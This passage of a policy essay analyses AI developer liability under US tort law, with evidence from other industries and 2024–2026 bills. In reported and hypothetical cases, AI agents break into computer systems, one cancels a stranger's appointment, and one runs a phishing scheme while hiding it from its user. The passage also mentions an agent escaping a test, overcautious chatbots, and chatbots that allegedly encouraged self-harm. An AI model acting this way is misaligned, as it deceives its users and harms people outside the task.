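The plaintiff must also show that the harm was a foreseeable result of what the defendant did, which often depends on how broadly the court describes the harm. Hardly anyone would have predicted that a scheduling agent would hack into a clinic and cancel a stranger's appointment, but many developers have warned that agents may pursue their goals by harmful means. Lior wants courts to use the broader description so that a company cannot escape liability just because its system failed in a new way. The Restatement leaves the choice to judgement and common sense. Courts can also often infer carelessness without understanding how the system works. Lior told Axios that a self-driving car running a red light may be sufficient evidence by itself.

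### Deliberate misuse

Tracing harm to the developer is harder when a criminal has deliberately misused the system, as in many of the catastrophes people fear. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. He thinks virtually all courts would refuse to hold the developer liable merely for releasing the model. Courts already limit even negligence claims of this kind. A car dealer, for instance, has no duty to check that a customer has a valid driving licence.

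He nevertheless rejects the view that developers should never be liable for misuse, and a Florida case may show when a court would hold them liable. A widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

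Foreseeability is easier to argue here than for a programming lesson, because a chatbot's developer can look for signs of violence in what users type. If the court still finds that OpenAI owed no duty, victims of larger crimes would have trouble suing a developer whose model gave the criminal more general help.

### Estimating a disaster that did not happen

Even a jury that knew exactly who was responsible would struggle with the risk figure in Weil's formula. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor complained in a 1991 dissent that courts rarely told juries anything more specific about punitive damages than to do what they thought best. Viscusi, who received funding from Exxon for his research, concluded that the calculations economists recommend are probably beyond a jury's competence. Jurors using Weil's formula would have much more guidance than O'Connor described, but they would have to supply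 a number that experts don't agree on.

A judge might not let the jury hear the 1 in 500 estimate. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), federal judges must exclude expert testimony that lacks a reliable method, and most states have similar rules. Judges ask, among other things, whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong. No expert can check the estimate against a record of past AI catastrophes. Weil's plan to build the estimate from model evaluations would help, because an expert could test whether a model is capable of a particular attack. The chance that the model would carry out the attack in the real world is much harder to test.

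Weil replies that a regulator has to make the same estimate earlier and with less evidence. That works well against someone who wants officials to decide whether a company may release its system. It is less convincing against rules that require cheap precautions, because a regulator often doesn't need a precise figure. Say a test costs $10 million and would halve the chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The test is worth requiring if that chance is more than 1 in 50,000, so the regulator doesn't need to know whether it is 1 in 500 or 1 in 5,000. But a jury would need to know, because its punitive award would be $2 billion at the higher figure and $200 million at the lower one.

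### The suits in late 2026

Courts had decided very little about AI developers' liability by late 2026. The most important ruling came in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A Florida mother had sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot. The federal judge let most of her claims proceed, including negligence and product liability for defects in the app's design, and was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The ruling meant only that the mother would have a valid claim if she could prove her allegations. Ramakrishnan notes that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and four others, so she never had to prove them.

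Ramakrishnan says negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. No state court had clearly settled whether software is a product or a service.

OpenAI faces the largest group of suits. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. In April a federal judge refused to pause a related case about a man who killed his mother and then himself, as the Daily Journal reported in *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Both decisions were procedural and did not address whether OpenAI was liable.

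Plaintiffs generally rely on conventional law. The claims in Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment, which covers lending a car to a drunk driver. Existing law suits cases like these fairly well, because the victim is identifiable, the injury is serious and a chat log may record what the system said. They will be less useful for predicting how a court would rule if an agent escaped from a test and hurt nobody.

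Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, following a suit by Florida in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were not. The complaints also discuss agents that commit computer crimes, citing the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Because attorneys general are public officials acting for whole states, a free-market supporter of private lawsuits may see them as much closer to regulators than to injured neighbours.

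### What would need a statute

Without new legislation, a court can award compensation for negligence and, in some states, for a defective product. If the developer was reckless, the court can add punitive damages, probably less than ten times the compensation. A bold state supreme court could extend strict liability to some AI testing. Thierer and Sacks have roughly these remedies in mind. The common law does provide them for ordinary accidents, but they do little to make a developer account for a catastrophe.

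The rest of Weil's plan mostly requires legislation. Only a statute can reliably establish strict liability for all dangerous AI systems, require insurance, or remove the recklessness requirement in a state like California. The Supreme Court's due process limits would still apply, since they bind legislatures as well as courts.

A statute could still help justify a high ratio, because courts defer more to penalties that a legislature has set in advance. In 1919 the Supreme Court let two railway passengers collect $75 each for an overcharge of 66 cents, a ratio of about 114 to 1, under an Arkansas law that set the penalty at $50 to $300. That favours Hanson's formula, since a legislature would fix M and F in advance, but a ruling that upheld $75 penalties may not extend to awards in the billions.

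Weil has always been open about preferring legislation. The need for it is a problem for people who recommend liability because it requires no new law, yet also expect it to deter the worst disasters. That deterrence would require legislators to decide which systems are dangerous, how much insurance they need and what a near miss should cost. Courts would still apply those rules after someone was hurt, but supporters of judge-made law would have to accept that legislators had written most of them.

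## What liability has done to safety and innovation in other industries

Legislators writing liability rules for AI could look at industries that have already faced heavy liability, or very little. Supporters and critics of liability both cite this history. Most of the research, however, concerns products that injure the people who buy or use them, so it applies better to some AI harms than to others.

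### Why some liability can increase research

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) studied American manufacturers. At the average level of liability costs in the sample, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by 15%, for example from 2% to 2.3%. At very high levels of liability costs, it reduced research spending. The link between liability and research was stronger for products than for manufacturing processes, which is consistent with companies redesigning products to avoid lawsuits.

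The study compared large companies in the 1980s. Those with risky, complicated products may pay more for insurance and also do more research, without the insurance costs causing the research. Viscusi later acknowledged that cause and effect are hard to separate here.

The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo offer a simple model of the positive effect in *Punishing Robots* (2019). A company's gain from replacing an old technology (O) with a new one (N) is

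(bN − bO) + (rO − rN) × H

Here b is the profit from each technology before liability, r is the chance that it injures someone, and H is what an injury would cost the company. A higher H makes safer technologies more attractive relative to riskier ones.

The formula assumes that the company stays in the market. If the company can stop selling, very heavy liability can discourage safer products too. Suppose a company's ladder earns $10 million a year and injures 20 people, while a safer design would earn $9 million and injure five. Prices stay the same, and developing the safer design costs the equivalent of $2 million a year.

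| Cost to the company per injury | Yearly profit, old ladder | Yearly profit, new ladder (before development costs) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10 million | $9 million | Keep the old ladder |
| $100,000 | $8 million | $8.5 million | Keep the old ladder |
| $500,000 | $0 | $6.5 million | Develop the new ladder |
| $1.5 million | −$20 million | $1.5 million | Stop selling ladders |

A new AI system may be both more useful and more dangerous than the one it replaces. Liability then discourages its release but encourages work on safeguards, as Weil wants. But the punitive damages he proposes could put a developer in the bottom row, where it would give up on the safer version too.

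### Doctors and medical devices

Liability can encourage innovation even when someone other than the innovator is liable. Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, studied state laws that capped damages for pain and suffering, which make up much of a typical malpractice award. Using patents from 1985 to 2005, they found that the caps reduced patenting of medical instruments by about 14%.

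Their explanation is that doctors with less fear of lawsuits buy less equipment designed to prevent mistakes, so inventors develop less of it. The decline was largest in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics. Patents for non-medical measuring instruments did not fall, so a general slump in those states probably doesn't explain the decline. The caps had no significant effect on the most valuable patents, so the loss is less serious than the 14% figure suggests.

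The Cato Institute published a summary of this study, although the result counts against the common free-market argument that liability discourages innovation. The result gives some support to Solowey, who writes about AI liability for Cato and wants users rather than AI providers to be responsible for many harms. A hospital that has to pay for an AI system's mistakes will probably pay more for a safer system.

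Liability can also discourage innovation, and medical implants are the clearest example. Vitek, a leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material and had far more money. DuPont won every case, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million, while its revenue from the implants had been only a few thousand dollars. Many suppliers stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants.

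In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (2019), Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, excluding jaw and breast implants, the main products in the lawsuits. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices after 1990. It also fell relative to patenting by foreign firms, which could more easily find other suppliers of materials. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting any benefit from fewer product failures. Congress exempted most material suppliers from liability in 1998, and implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later.

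Like DuPont, AI developers supply a general-purpose product to many small companies that could not pay a large judgment. A developer that fears lawsuits over medical advice might refuse to serve medical start-ups and keep selling to everyone else. Galasso and Luo mention AI as a field where this could happen. But DuPont did not design the implants, whereas a developer's training largely determines how its model behaves, so making the developer pay is more likely to produce a safer product.

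Lawsuits against the makers did less damage. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was fighting a major group of lawsuits, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the same category. Applications recovered soon after the lawsuits ended, other product categories were unaffected, and patenting did not slow. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones.

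Galasso and Luo found that the availability of public injury reports also substantially affected the likelihood of a lawsuit. For about 100 categories of device, the Food and Drug Administration kept some injury reports in a database it never disclosed. Victims of AI systems may have even more trouble learning what happened, so reporting rules could make liability work better.

### Whether lawsuits prevent accidents

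Some states have no-fault car insurance, under which drivers' own insurers pay for their injuries and the law restricts lawsuits against the other driver. If the threat of a lawsuit makes people drive carefully, these states should have more crashes. Elisabeth Landes estimated in 1982 that fatal accidents rose by as much as 10% to 15% in states with strict limits on lawsuits. David Loughran of RAND found no such effect in 2001. Drivers already have good reason to be careful, since they could die in a crash. A software company's managers usually face no comparable danger from an ordinary AI accident, so liability could matter more to them.

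There is less evidence that malpractice law improves safety. In a 1996 study of Medicare patients with serious heart disease, Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found that limits on liability cut medical spending by 5% to 9% without substantially affecting deaths or complications. Fear of lawsuits had apparently led doctors to order care that did their patients little good. The AI equivalent would be the overcautious chatbot that Ramakrishnan fears.

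For accidents more generally, some evidence suggests that limiting liability saves lives. Viscusi, in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (2012), cites a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, who estimated that tort reforms led to 24,000 fewer accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000, excluding deaths involving motor vehicles. One possible reason is that lower liability costs make medicines and safety equipment cheaper. But states that passed reforms may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not fully measure, and the total does not show which products became safer.

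Viscusi's research on punitive damages and chemical accidents is more relevant to Weil's plan, because these accidents often hurt people who never dealt with the company. Viscusi reports that between 1988 and 1992, the four states that generally barred punitive damages had 10.1 toxic chemical accidents per 100,000 people, compared with 10.8 in states that allowed them and barred companies from insuring against them. The difference was not statistically significant. In both groups, 36% of facilities reduced their toxic discharges.

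Companies may have failed to respond because they couldn't predict the awards. These results show that the mere possibility of a very large award may not make companies more careful, but they don't show that Weil's formula would fail, because it is meant to tie awards to risk.

### Small aircraft

Ball points out in Hyperdimensional that many innovative technologies, including COVID vaccines and SpaceX launches, have had some protection from lawsuits. The protection may have helped them succeed, but Congress may also be more willing to protect an industry it already considers valuable. Comparing an industry before and after Congress protected it can help distinguish these explanations.

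American manufacturers shipped about 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994, according to *General Aviation* (2001), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. The industry's costs for claims and legal defence rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. By 1987, the three main makers of single-engine planes estimated their liability costs at $70,000 to $100,000 per plane. They could face lawsuits over planes that were decades old.

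The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most lawsuits against a manufacturer once a plane was 18 years old. Cessna started making single-engine piston planes again, and the industry's shipments tripled to 2,816 by 2000. One large manufacturer's open lawsuits fell from around 900 in the early 1980s to about 80 at the time of the GAO report.

Liability was only one reason for the industry's decline. Recessions had reduced demand, Congress had repealed a tax credit for business investment, and buyers could choose from thousands of used planes that would last for decades. After 1994 the economy was strong, and shared ownership of business aircraft became popular. GAO's six experts rated the act as the main cause of the recovery in manufacturing, though three of them came from aviation associations, including the manufacturers' own. The average price of a new piston plane rose by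 25% after inflation between 1994 and 1999, partly because companies were building more advanced models. The industry did not return to its old size. GAMA (2026), the manufacturers' association, counted 3,230 airplane shipments in 2025, and its members include foreign companies.

The act also made flying safer, according to Helland and Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2008). They compared planes that had lost liability coverage with planes that still had it, using a sample of 20,000 aircraft between 1982 and 2003. Losing coverage reduced the chance of an accident by about 11%. A separate test, using planes that turned 18 after the act passed, gave almost the same result. When the researchers pretended that the act had passed in 1987, the effect disappeared, as it should if the act was the cause. The published version put the reduction at 13.6%, according to Marginal Revolution's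 *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

Owners who could no longer sue the manufacturer seem to have become more careful. They flew much less at night and retired more of their planes, and some evidence suggests that they wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) found that liability had also made flying more dangerous by making new planes so expensive that old ones stayed in use. The ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000.

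These findings are good evidence that liability can backfire. But Helland and Tabarrok studied planes whose design was already fixed, so their result doesn't show whether liability leads manufacturers to design safer planes. Pilots can also protect themselves in ways that bystanders can't. A business might supervise its AI agent more closely if it couldn't sue the developer, but a patient can't take precautions against someone else's agent cancelling their appointment.

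### Childhood vaccines

Lawsuits nearly drove the vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough off the American market in the 1980s. Families filed only nine product liability suits over the vaccine between 1978 and 1981, but by the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 a year, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales from the vaccine.

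The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 limited vaccine makers' liability and created a no-fault fund for injured children, funded by a tax on each dose. Families must apply to the fund before they can sue. Manufacturers kept producing vaccines, and research increased. Amy Finkelstein (2004) studied the act and two other policies that made vaccines more profitable. According to Galasso and Luo, she found that these policies were associated with an average 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new vaccines. The other two policies increased demand for hepatitis B and flu vaccines, so the average does not measure the effect of liability protection alone.

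Vaccines also became safer after manufacturers gained protection from lawsuits. During the 1990s, a new whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects replaced the old one in the United States. Lawsuits and bad publicity may have helped start work on the new vaccine, but Japan had used a vaccine of this kind since 1981, and American regulators had to approve each product.

The vaccine injury fund is a useful model for AI in that it compensates injured people without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. It also suits a product that protects people who never buy it, which is how Ramakrishnan describes some AI systems. But the government tests and approves vaccines before sale and has a list of known side effects. An AI company with the same protection from lawsuits would have much less oversight unless Congress also created a regulator. A fund of this kind would also be too small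 to cover a catastrophe.

### Online platforms

Before Section 230, a website could increase its liability by trying to remove harmful posts. In 1991 a federal court in New York held that CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter it had not reviewed. In 1995 a New York state court treated Prodigy as the publisher of its users' messages, partly because it moderated them. Congress passed Section 230 the next year so that companies could moderate posts without becoming liable for the ones they left up.

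American companies went on to dominate social media and online reviews. Section 230 probably helped, since a site with millions of posts a day could not check each one for defamation. But they also had a large home market, plentiful venture capital and rapidly improving internet connections. Section 230 doesn't cover copyright, and a 1998 law generally protects a platform from copyright damages only if it removes infringing material when the owner complains. YouTube grew enormously under that rule, which suggests that platforms could have withstood somewhat more liability than they faced under Section 230.

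Congress narrowed Section 230 in 2018 to allow more lawsuits over sex trafficking, and Craigslist closed its entire personal ads section. Like the companies that stopped supplying implant makers, Craigslist found it easier to drop a small, risky line of business than to separate lawful customers from dangerous ones.

The harm from immunity often fell on people who had not agreed to the risk. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend used fake profiles on the dating app Grindr to send more than a thousand men to Herrick's home and workplace. Herrick complained repeatedly and then sued Grindr, but the courts dismissed his case, largely because of Section 230. He resembles the bystanders in the AI debate more than a pilot or a patient does. Section 230 let online platforms grow quickly, but it also removed much of their financial reason to protect people like him.

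### The cost of lawsuits and the cost of regulation

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Institute for Legal Reform has raised its estimate of the country's tort costs to $529 billion for 2022. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's 2025 report put the cost of federal regulation at $2.155 trillion a year. Comparing these figures has the same flaw as Reason's comparison of older ones, because only the regulatory total includes the cost of precautions.

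The larger number also excludes the rules' benefits. For major federal rules from the ten years to September 2016, the White House Office of Management and Budget estimated yearly costs of $78 billion to $115 billion and yearly benefits of $287 billion to $911 billion. Those estimates came from the agencies that wrote the rules, and much of the benefit came from cleaner air. No comparable official estimate exists for the accidents that lawsuits prevent.

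The vaccine fund compensates victims with far lower overheads than the tort system, but the flat tax on each dose that finances it gives a company no reward for making a safer vaccine.

Even an accurate national total of tort costs would have little bearing on AI. Viscusi reports that insurers collected $2.8 billion in product liability premiums in 2008, while the tort totals run to hundreds of billions. Product liability cost more than those premiums because many large companies insure themselves, but car accidents and other ordinary disputes still account for far more of the total than defective products do.

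### Ball's verdict and Weil's

Ball considers the expansion of liability since the 1960s a failure. The aircraft and implant studies support this view for two industries, and Viscusi adds that long-term safety trends appear unrelated to surges in liability. American motor vehicle deaths fell from 33.38 per 10,000 vehicles in 1913 to 1.51 in 2008. But a trend that long has many causes and can't show how many people would have died under different liability rules. The device study found safer products after lawsuits, and moderate liability seems to have increased research. The evidence supports the narrower criticism that liability works badly when companies can't predict it or when it falls on a company with little control over the danger.

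Liability is harder to predict for new technology. Viscusi asked a group of state judges which of two drugs a manufacturer should market. The old drug killed 1 patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was 1 in 150,000, but the true figure was uncertain. 57% of the judges chose the old drug, explaining that companies receive less blame for familiar dangers. Jurors can also punish a company for studying a risk. One jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages against Chrysler after the company had weighed the cost of changing a door latch against the benefit. An AI developer that writes down the probability of a disaster before releasing a model may worry about the same reaction.

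Weil is right that fears for innovation are often overstated, at least when liability is moderate. But he also says liability will slow innovation only when a product's risks rival its benefits, and DuPont is a counterexample. It won every lawsuit, yet the cost of defending itself was enough to drive suppliers away from useful products. Weil's plan would make a company's costs harder to predict, because damages would depend partly on a jury's estimate of a catastrophe that never happened. The studies that found more research under moderate liability are therefore weak support for punitive awards of $2 billion.

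None of this research measures whether liability prevents unprecedented disasters, so for now that question can only be studied in theory. In a model of AI products by Chen et al., making companies pay more than the harm they cause in ordinary accidents can leave society better off even if it reduces research, which partly supports Weil. But when companies in the model can direct research specifically at extreme risks, liability alone can't produce the best result, and regulation that limits those risks can do better.

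## How free-market groups responded when liability bills were written

Since 2024, legislators have drafted several bills that would make AI developers liable for harm. Readers can now compare what free-market writers say about liability with how they respond to these bills. A person can favour lawsuits and still think that a particular bill defines harm too broadly or holds the wrong company liable, so opposing a bill isn't hypocritical on its own.

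### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, the best-known of these bills, is a poor test of these groups' views on liability because it was mostly regulation. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024 to cover models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train. Its final version required developers to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. California's attorney general could sue developers that broke the rules, but the bill gave injured people no new right to sue.

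Dean Ball opposed California's SB 1047 early on, largely because he thought no developer could release a model openly if held responsible for what strangers did with it. Most of the bill's duties applied before any harm occurred, so someone who prefers liability to regulation could consistently oppose it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest models. The law California passed the next year focuses on disclosure.

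### Rhode Island's S 358

S 358, which Weil helped design, is a much better test because it contains no licences, audits or safety protocols. It would change only who pays after an AI system hurts someone who wasn't using it.

Weil explains the bill with an AI agent whose user tells it to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this from the user. Say it takes $3,000 from each of 400 people. Under current Rhode Island law, the victims would have to name a precaution that the developer failed to take and that would have prevented the theft. Under S 358, they would have to prove two things:

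1. The agent's conduct would have been a tort if a human had done it.
2. Neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended this conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

The developer would then owe the $1.2 million, no matter how careful it had been. Theft also depends on the thief's intent, and many people doubt that an AI system intends anything. The bill therefore lets the court presume that the agent had the state of mind a judge or jury would infer from the same behavior in a human, though the developer can try to rebut that presumption.

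S 358 avoids two of the main free-market objections to liability. It gives claims to strangers, who could not have negotiated a contract with the developer, and it doesn't cover deliberate misuse. If the user had asked for the phishing emails, the victims would have no claim against the developer.

Kevin Frazier still criticised the bill. In AI Frontiers on June 4, 2025, he objected that a developer could be liable after exercising considerable care, and that the presumption would make these cases much easier to win. Both points are accurate, but the bill is meant to have those effects. Someone innocent has to bear the $1.2 million in the phishing case, and Frazier does not explain why it should be the victims.

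S 358 was then pending in the state Senate's Judiciary Committee. In October 2026 Weil was still describing the same gap in the law, warning that existing law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

### Frazier and Weil on the moratorium

Frazier was writing mainly about a budget bill the House had just passed, which contained a ten-year moratorium on many state AI laws. Legislators, most of them in the states, were considering more than 1,000 draft bills on AI. He argued that because AI products are national, companies need more lawyers with every new state law, and small companies can't afford as many as the big laboratories. He also doubted that state officials had the expertise to enforce such laws, or that there were enough qualified auditors. Companies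 might respond with "accountability theatre", producing paperwork without becoming safer.

Frazier was nearly as doubtful about ordinary tort law. He thought it premature to rely on it heavily while the technology was poorly understood, because judges without technical training could shape the industry in unintended ways. He wanted Congress to set clear rules, and acknowledged that without them, courts would probably decide who pays through suits like the one against Character.AI. The moratorium contained no such rules, so if it had passed alone, it would have left AI largely to courts he thought were unready.

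Weil replied eight days later. He agreed that governments know little about managing AI risk, but thought this was a reason to prefer liability. He expected Congress to do nothing, given its record on technology. He also disputed that state liability rules would form a confusing patchwork. The basic elements of negligence are much the same in every state, and strict liability imposes no compliance steps that could vary by state.

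Weil is right that strict liability rarely makes conflicting demands. If one state requires a test that another forbids, a developer can't obey both, but it can always pay victims in one state and not in the other. He goes too far, however, in saying that strict liability would "avoid patchwork problems entirely", because states could still disagree about which systems to cover, whether purely financial losses count and how large punitive damages may be.

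Strict liability in only some states would also weaken the incentive Weil wants. Suppose an AI agent would do $50 million of harm to strangers across the country, and a $20 million safeguard would prevent all of it. If only a tenth of the victims live in states with strict liability, and victims elsewhere can't prove negligence, the safeguard saves the developer just $5 million, so the developer won't buy it. The safeguard pays for itself only once 40% of the victims live in strict-liability states. Weil accepts that there is a case for a federal rule. He and Frazier disagree mainly about whether to block the states before one exists.

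### What preemption would have left in place

The House text of the moratorium listed civil liability among the requirements states could not impose on AI. It exempted generally applicable laws that treat AI like other systems doing the same job. An ordinary negligence suit would therefore probably have survived, while S 358, which applies only to AI, would not. The moratorium would have kept roughly the remedies on Adam Thierer's list and stopped state legislatures from adding to them.

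It could have prevented a state's legislature from imposing strict liability on AI testing by statute, while the state's highest court could probably still have declared some of that testing abnormally dangerous, because that doctrine covers blasting and much else. Ball complains that judges created strict product liability without any legislature's vote, and strict liability for AI would again have been left to judges.

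On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state's tort law. Later proposals for preemption (federal law displacing state law) also differ in how they treat liability.

A draft statute by Ball would stop states from regulating how developers design, train, evaluate and release their models. It would preserve general laws, explicitly including the common law. A preemption law that didn't mention the common law might bar tort claims over AI, because the Supreme Court has sometimes treated a tort duty as a form of state regulation. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held that a federal law barring extra state "requirements" for approved medical devices also barred a patient's suit over a catheter that had burst.

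Even a law that explicitly preserves tort claims may not protect all of them. Under the law at issue in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), meeting federal car safety standards did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. The Supreme Court still blocked a suit over a car without airbags, because regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. If Congress let AI developers choose among several safety tests, a developer could argue that a jury may not hold it liable for its choice.

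Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026, the Trump America AI Act, would impose a duty of care on AI developers and companies that deploy AI. It would displace some state AI rules but let states give people more protection. The bill's stated aim is a single national rulebook, but Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) says the bill's clause preserving general state law may leave states considerable room.

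In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Ordinary negligence law doesn't target AI development. S 358 is harder to classify, because it makes developers pay but doesn't regulate how they build their systems.

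A Senate draft in September went further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators wanted a federal duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, and that their draft would override state AI laws. A duty of care does little for victims unless they can sue a company that breaches it.

Some proposals would reduce liability more directly. Frazier mentions SB 813, a California bill that would have shielded developers from liability claims if they followed standards set by third parties. The bill resembles Ball's plan for private regulators, under which victims of misuse would lose claims they may have today. Supporters of preemption can truthfully say that most of these drafts leave general tort law alone, but the safe harbours would remove some of it.

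### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims over them. In his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car that injures a child, and asks why parents should be able to sue the toy's maker but not the AI's. His argument is close to Daniel Lyons's principle that the law should treat the same harm the same way whether or not AI caused it.

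Individuals and state attorneys general could bring claims against developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and strict liability for some defects. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a company that deploys someone else's system could be liable for misusing it or modifying it without permission, but could otherwise ask to leave the case if the developer was available and able to pay. Jack Solowey of the Cato Institute would object to that part, since he thinks the user can usually prevent harm more cheaply than the developer can.

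Most of these claims also appear on Thierer's list, which Reason relayed in 2023. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* nevertheless opposed the bill. It argued that developers would spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their tools instead of keeping America ahead.

A magazine can publish writers who disagree, but this objection would count against any liability rule that works. The rule in the quarry case was meant to make the company buy mats, even though it could have spent that money on cutting more stone. Someone who accepts lawsuits because they make companies careful can't consistently object just because companies spend money on precautions.

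The bill's definition of harm is easier to criticise. As Reason quotes it, the definition includes emotional distress and the "distortion of a person's behavior that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person". A jury could apply those words to a chatbot that flatters its users or persuades them of unpopular opinions. General tort law limits claims for purely emotional injuries much more strictly, so the definition would go beyond applying existing rules to a new product.

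R Street's essay on America's "litigation addiction" opposed the bill too, partly out of concern for small companies. The bill gives that concern some support. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section*, a developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a covered product. A five-person start-up that retrains a published model for dentists could therefore face the same claims as the laboratory that built the model.

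The bill is based partly on a model product liability act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts bills for state legislators who favour limited government, according to the law firm Leake & Andersson in *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. This doesn't show that the council supports the AI version, but it makes it harder to describe the whole bill as the work of people hostile to business.

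The AI LEAD Act might change little for the patient whose appointment someone else's AI agent cancelled. It would settle whether software is a product, but she would generally still have to show that the agent was defective or that its developer was careless.

Reason thought the bill was unlikely to pass as written. A year after introducing it, Hawley was still asking Congress to make AI companies pay for the harm they cause.

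### The bills of autumn 2026

By then, AI agents had broken into real companies' systems, and the idea of relying on liability had more supporters. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee on September 15 that safety was best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* (Wright, 2026) reports that he was warning the committee against exempting AI companies from liability. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him as also saying that the government will not be a "liability shield" for AI companies.

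Hawley held a hearing on September 30 about the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. Chris Painter, president of the evaluator METR, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a security test and that roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. Hawley summarized the rule he wanted as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

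The bill he announced that week with Chris Murphy, a Democrat, is milder than that. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) sets out its main terms. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which requires proof of intent. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable for knowingly letting an agent cause reckless damage. A developer that took reasonable precautions would not be liable under this bill, even if its agent caused damage.

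Most Republicans on the subcommittee were closer to Trump's position than to Hawley's, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Rick Scott and Joni Ernst both stressed the danger of falling behind China. At the hearing, Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, praised the common law as "flexible and adaptable", as many free-market writers do, but still asked for new legislation that would impose strict liability when an agent kills or injures someone or damages critical infrastructure. That rule would be narrower than Weil's plan and would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

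Trahan, a Democrat who had co-written a preemption bill, published her own draft, the CLAIM Act, a week later. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, and Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. The patient would have a strong claim under it. Of the bills, it best matches Joe Lonsdale's statement three weeks earlier that AI companies should be liable for the damage they cause.

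Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute argued for a single federal framework two days after Trahan's draft appeared. His argument was about which level of government should write the rules, and it would support a national liability statute or a national limit on liability equally well.

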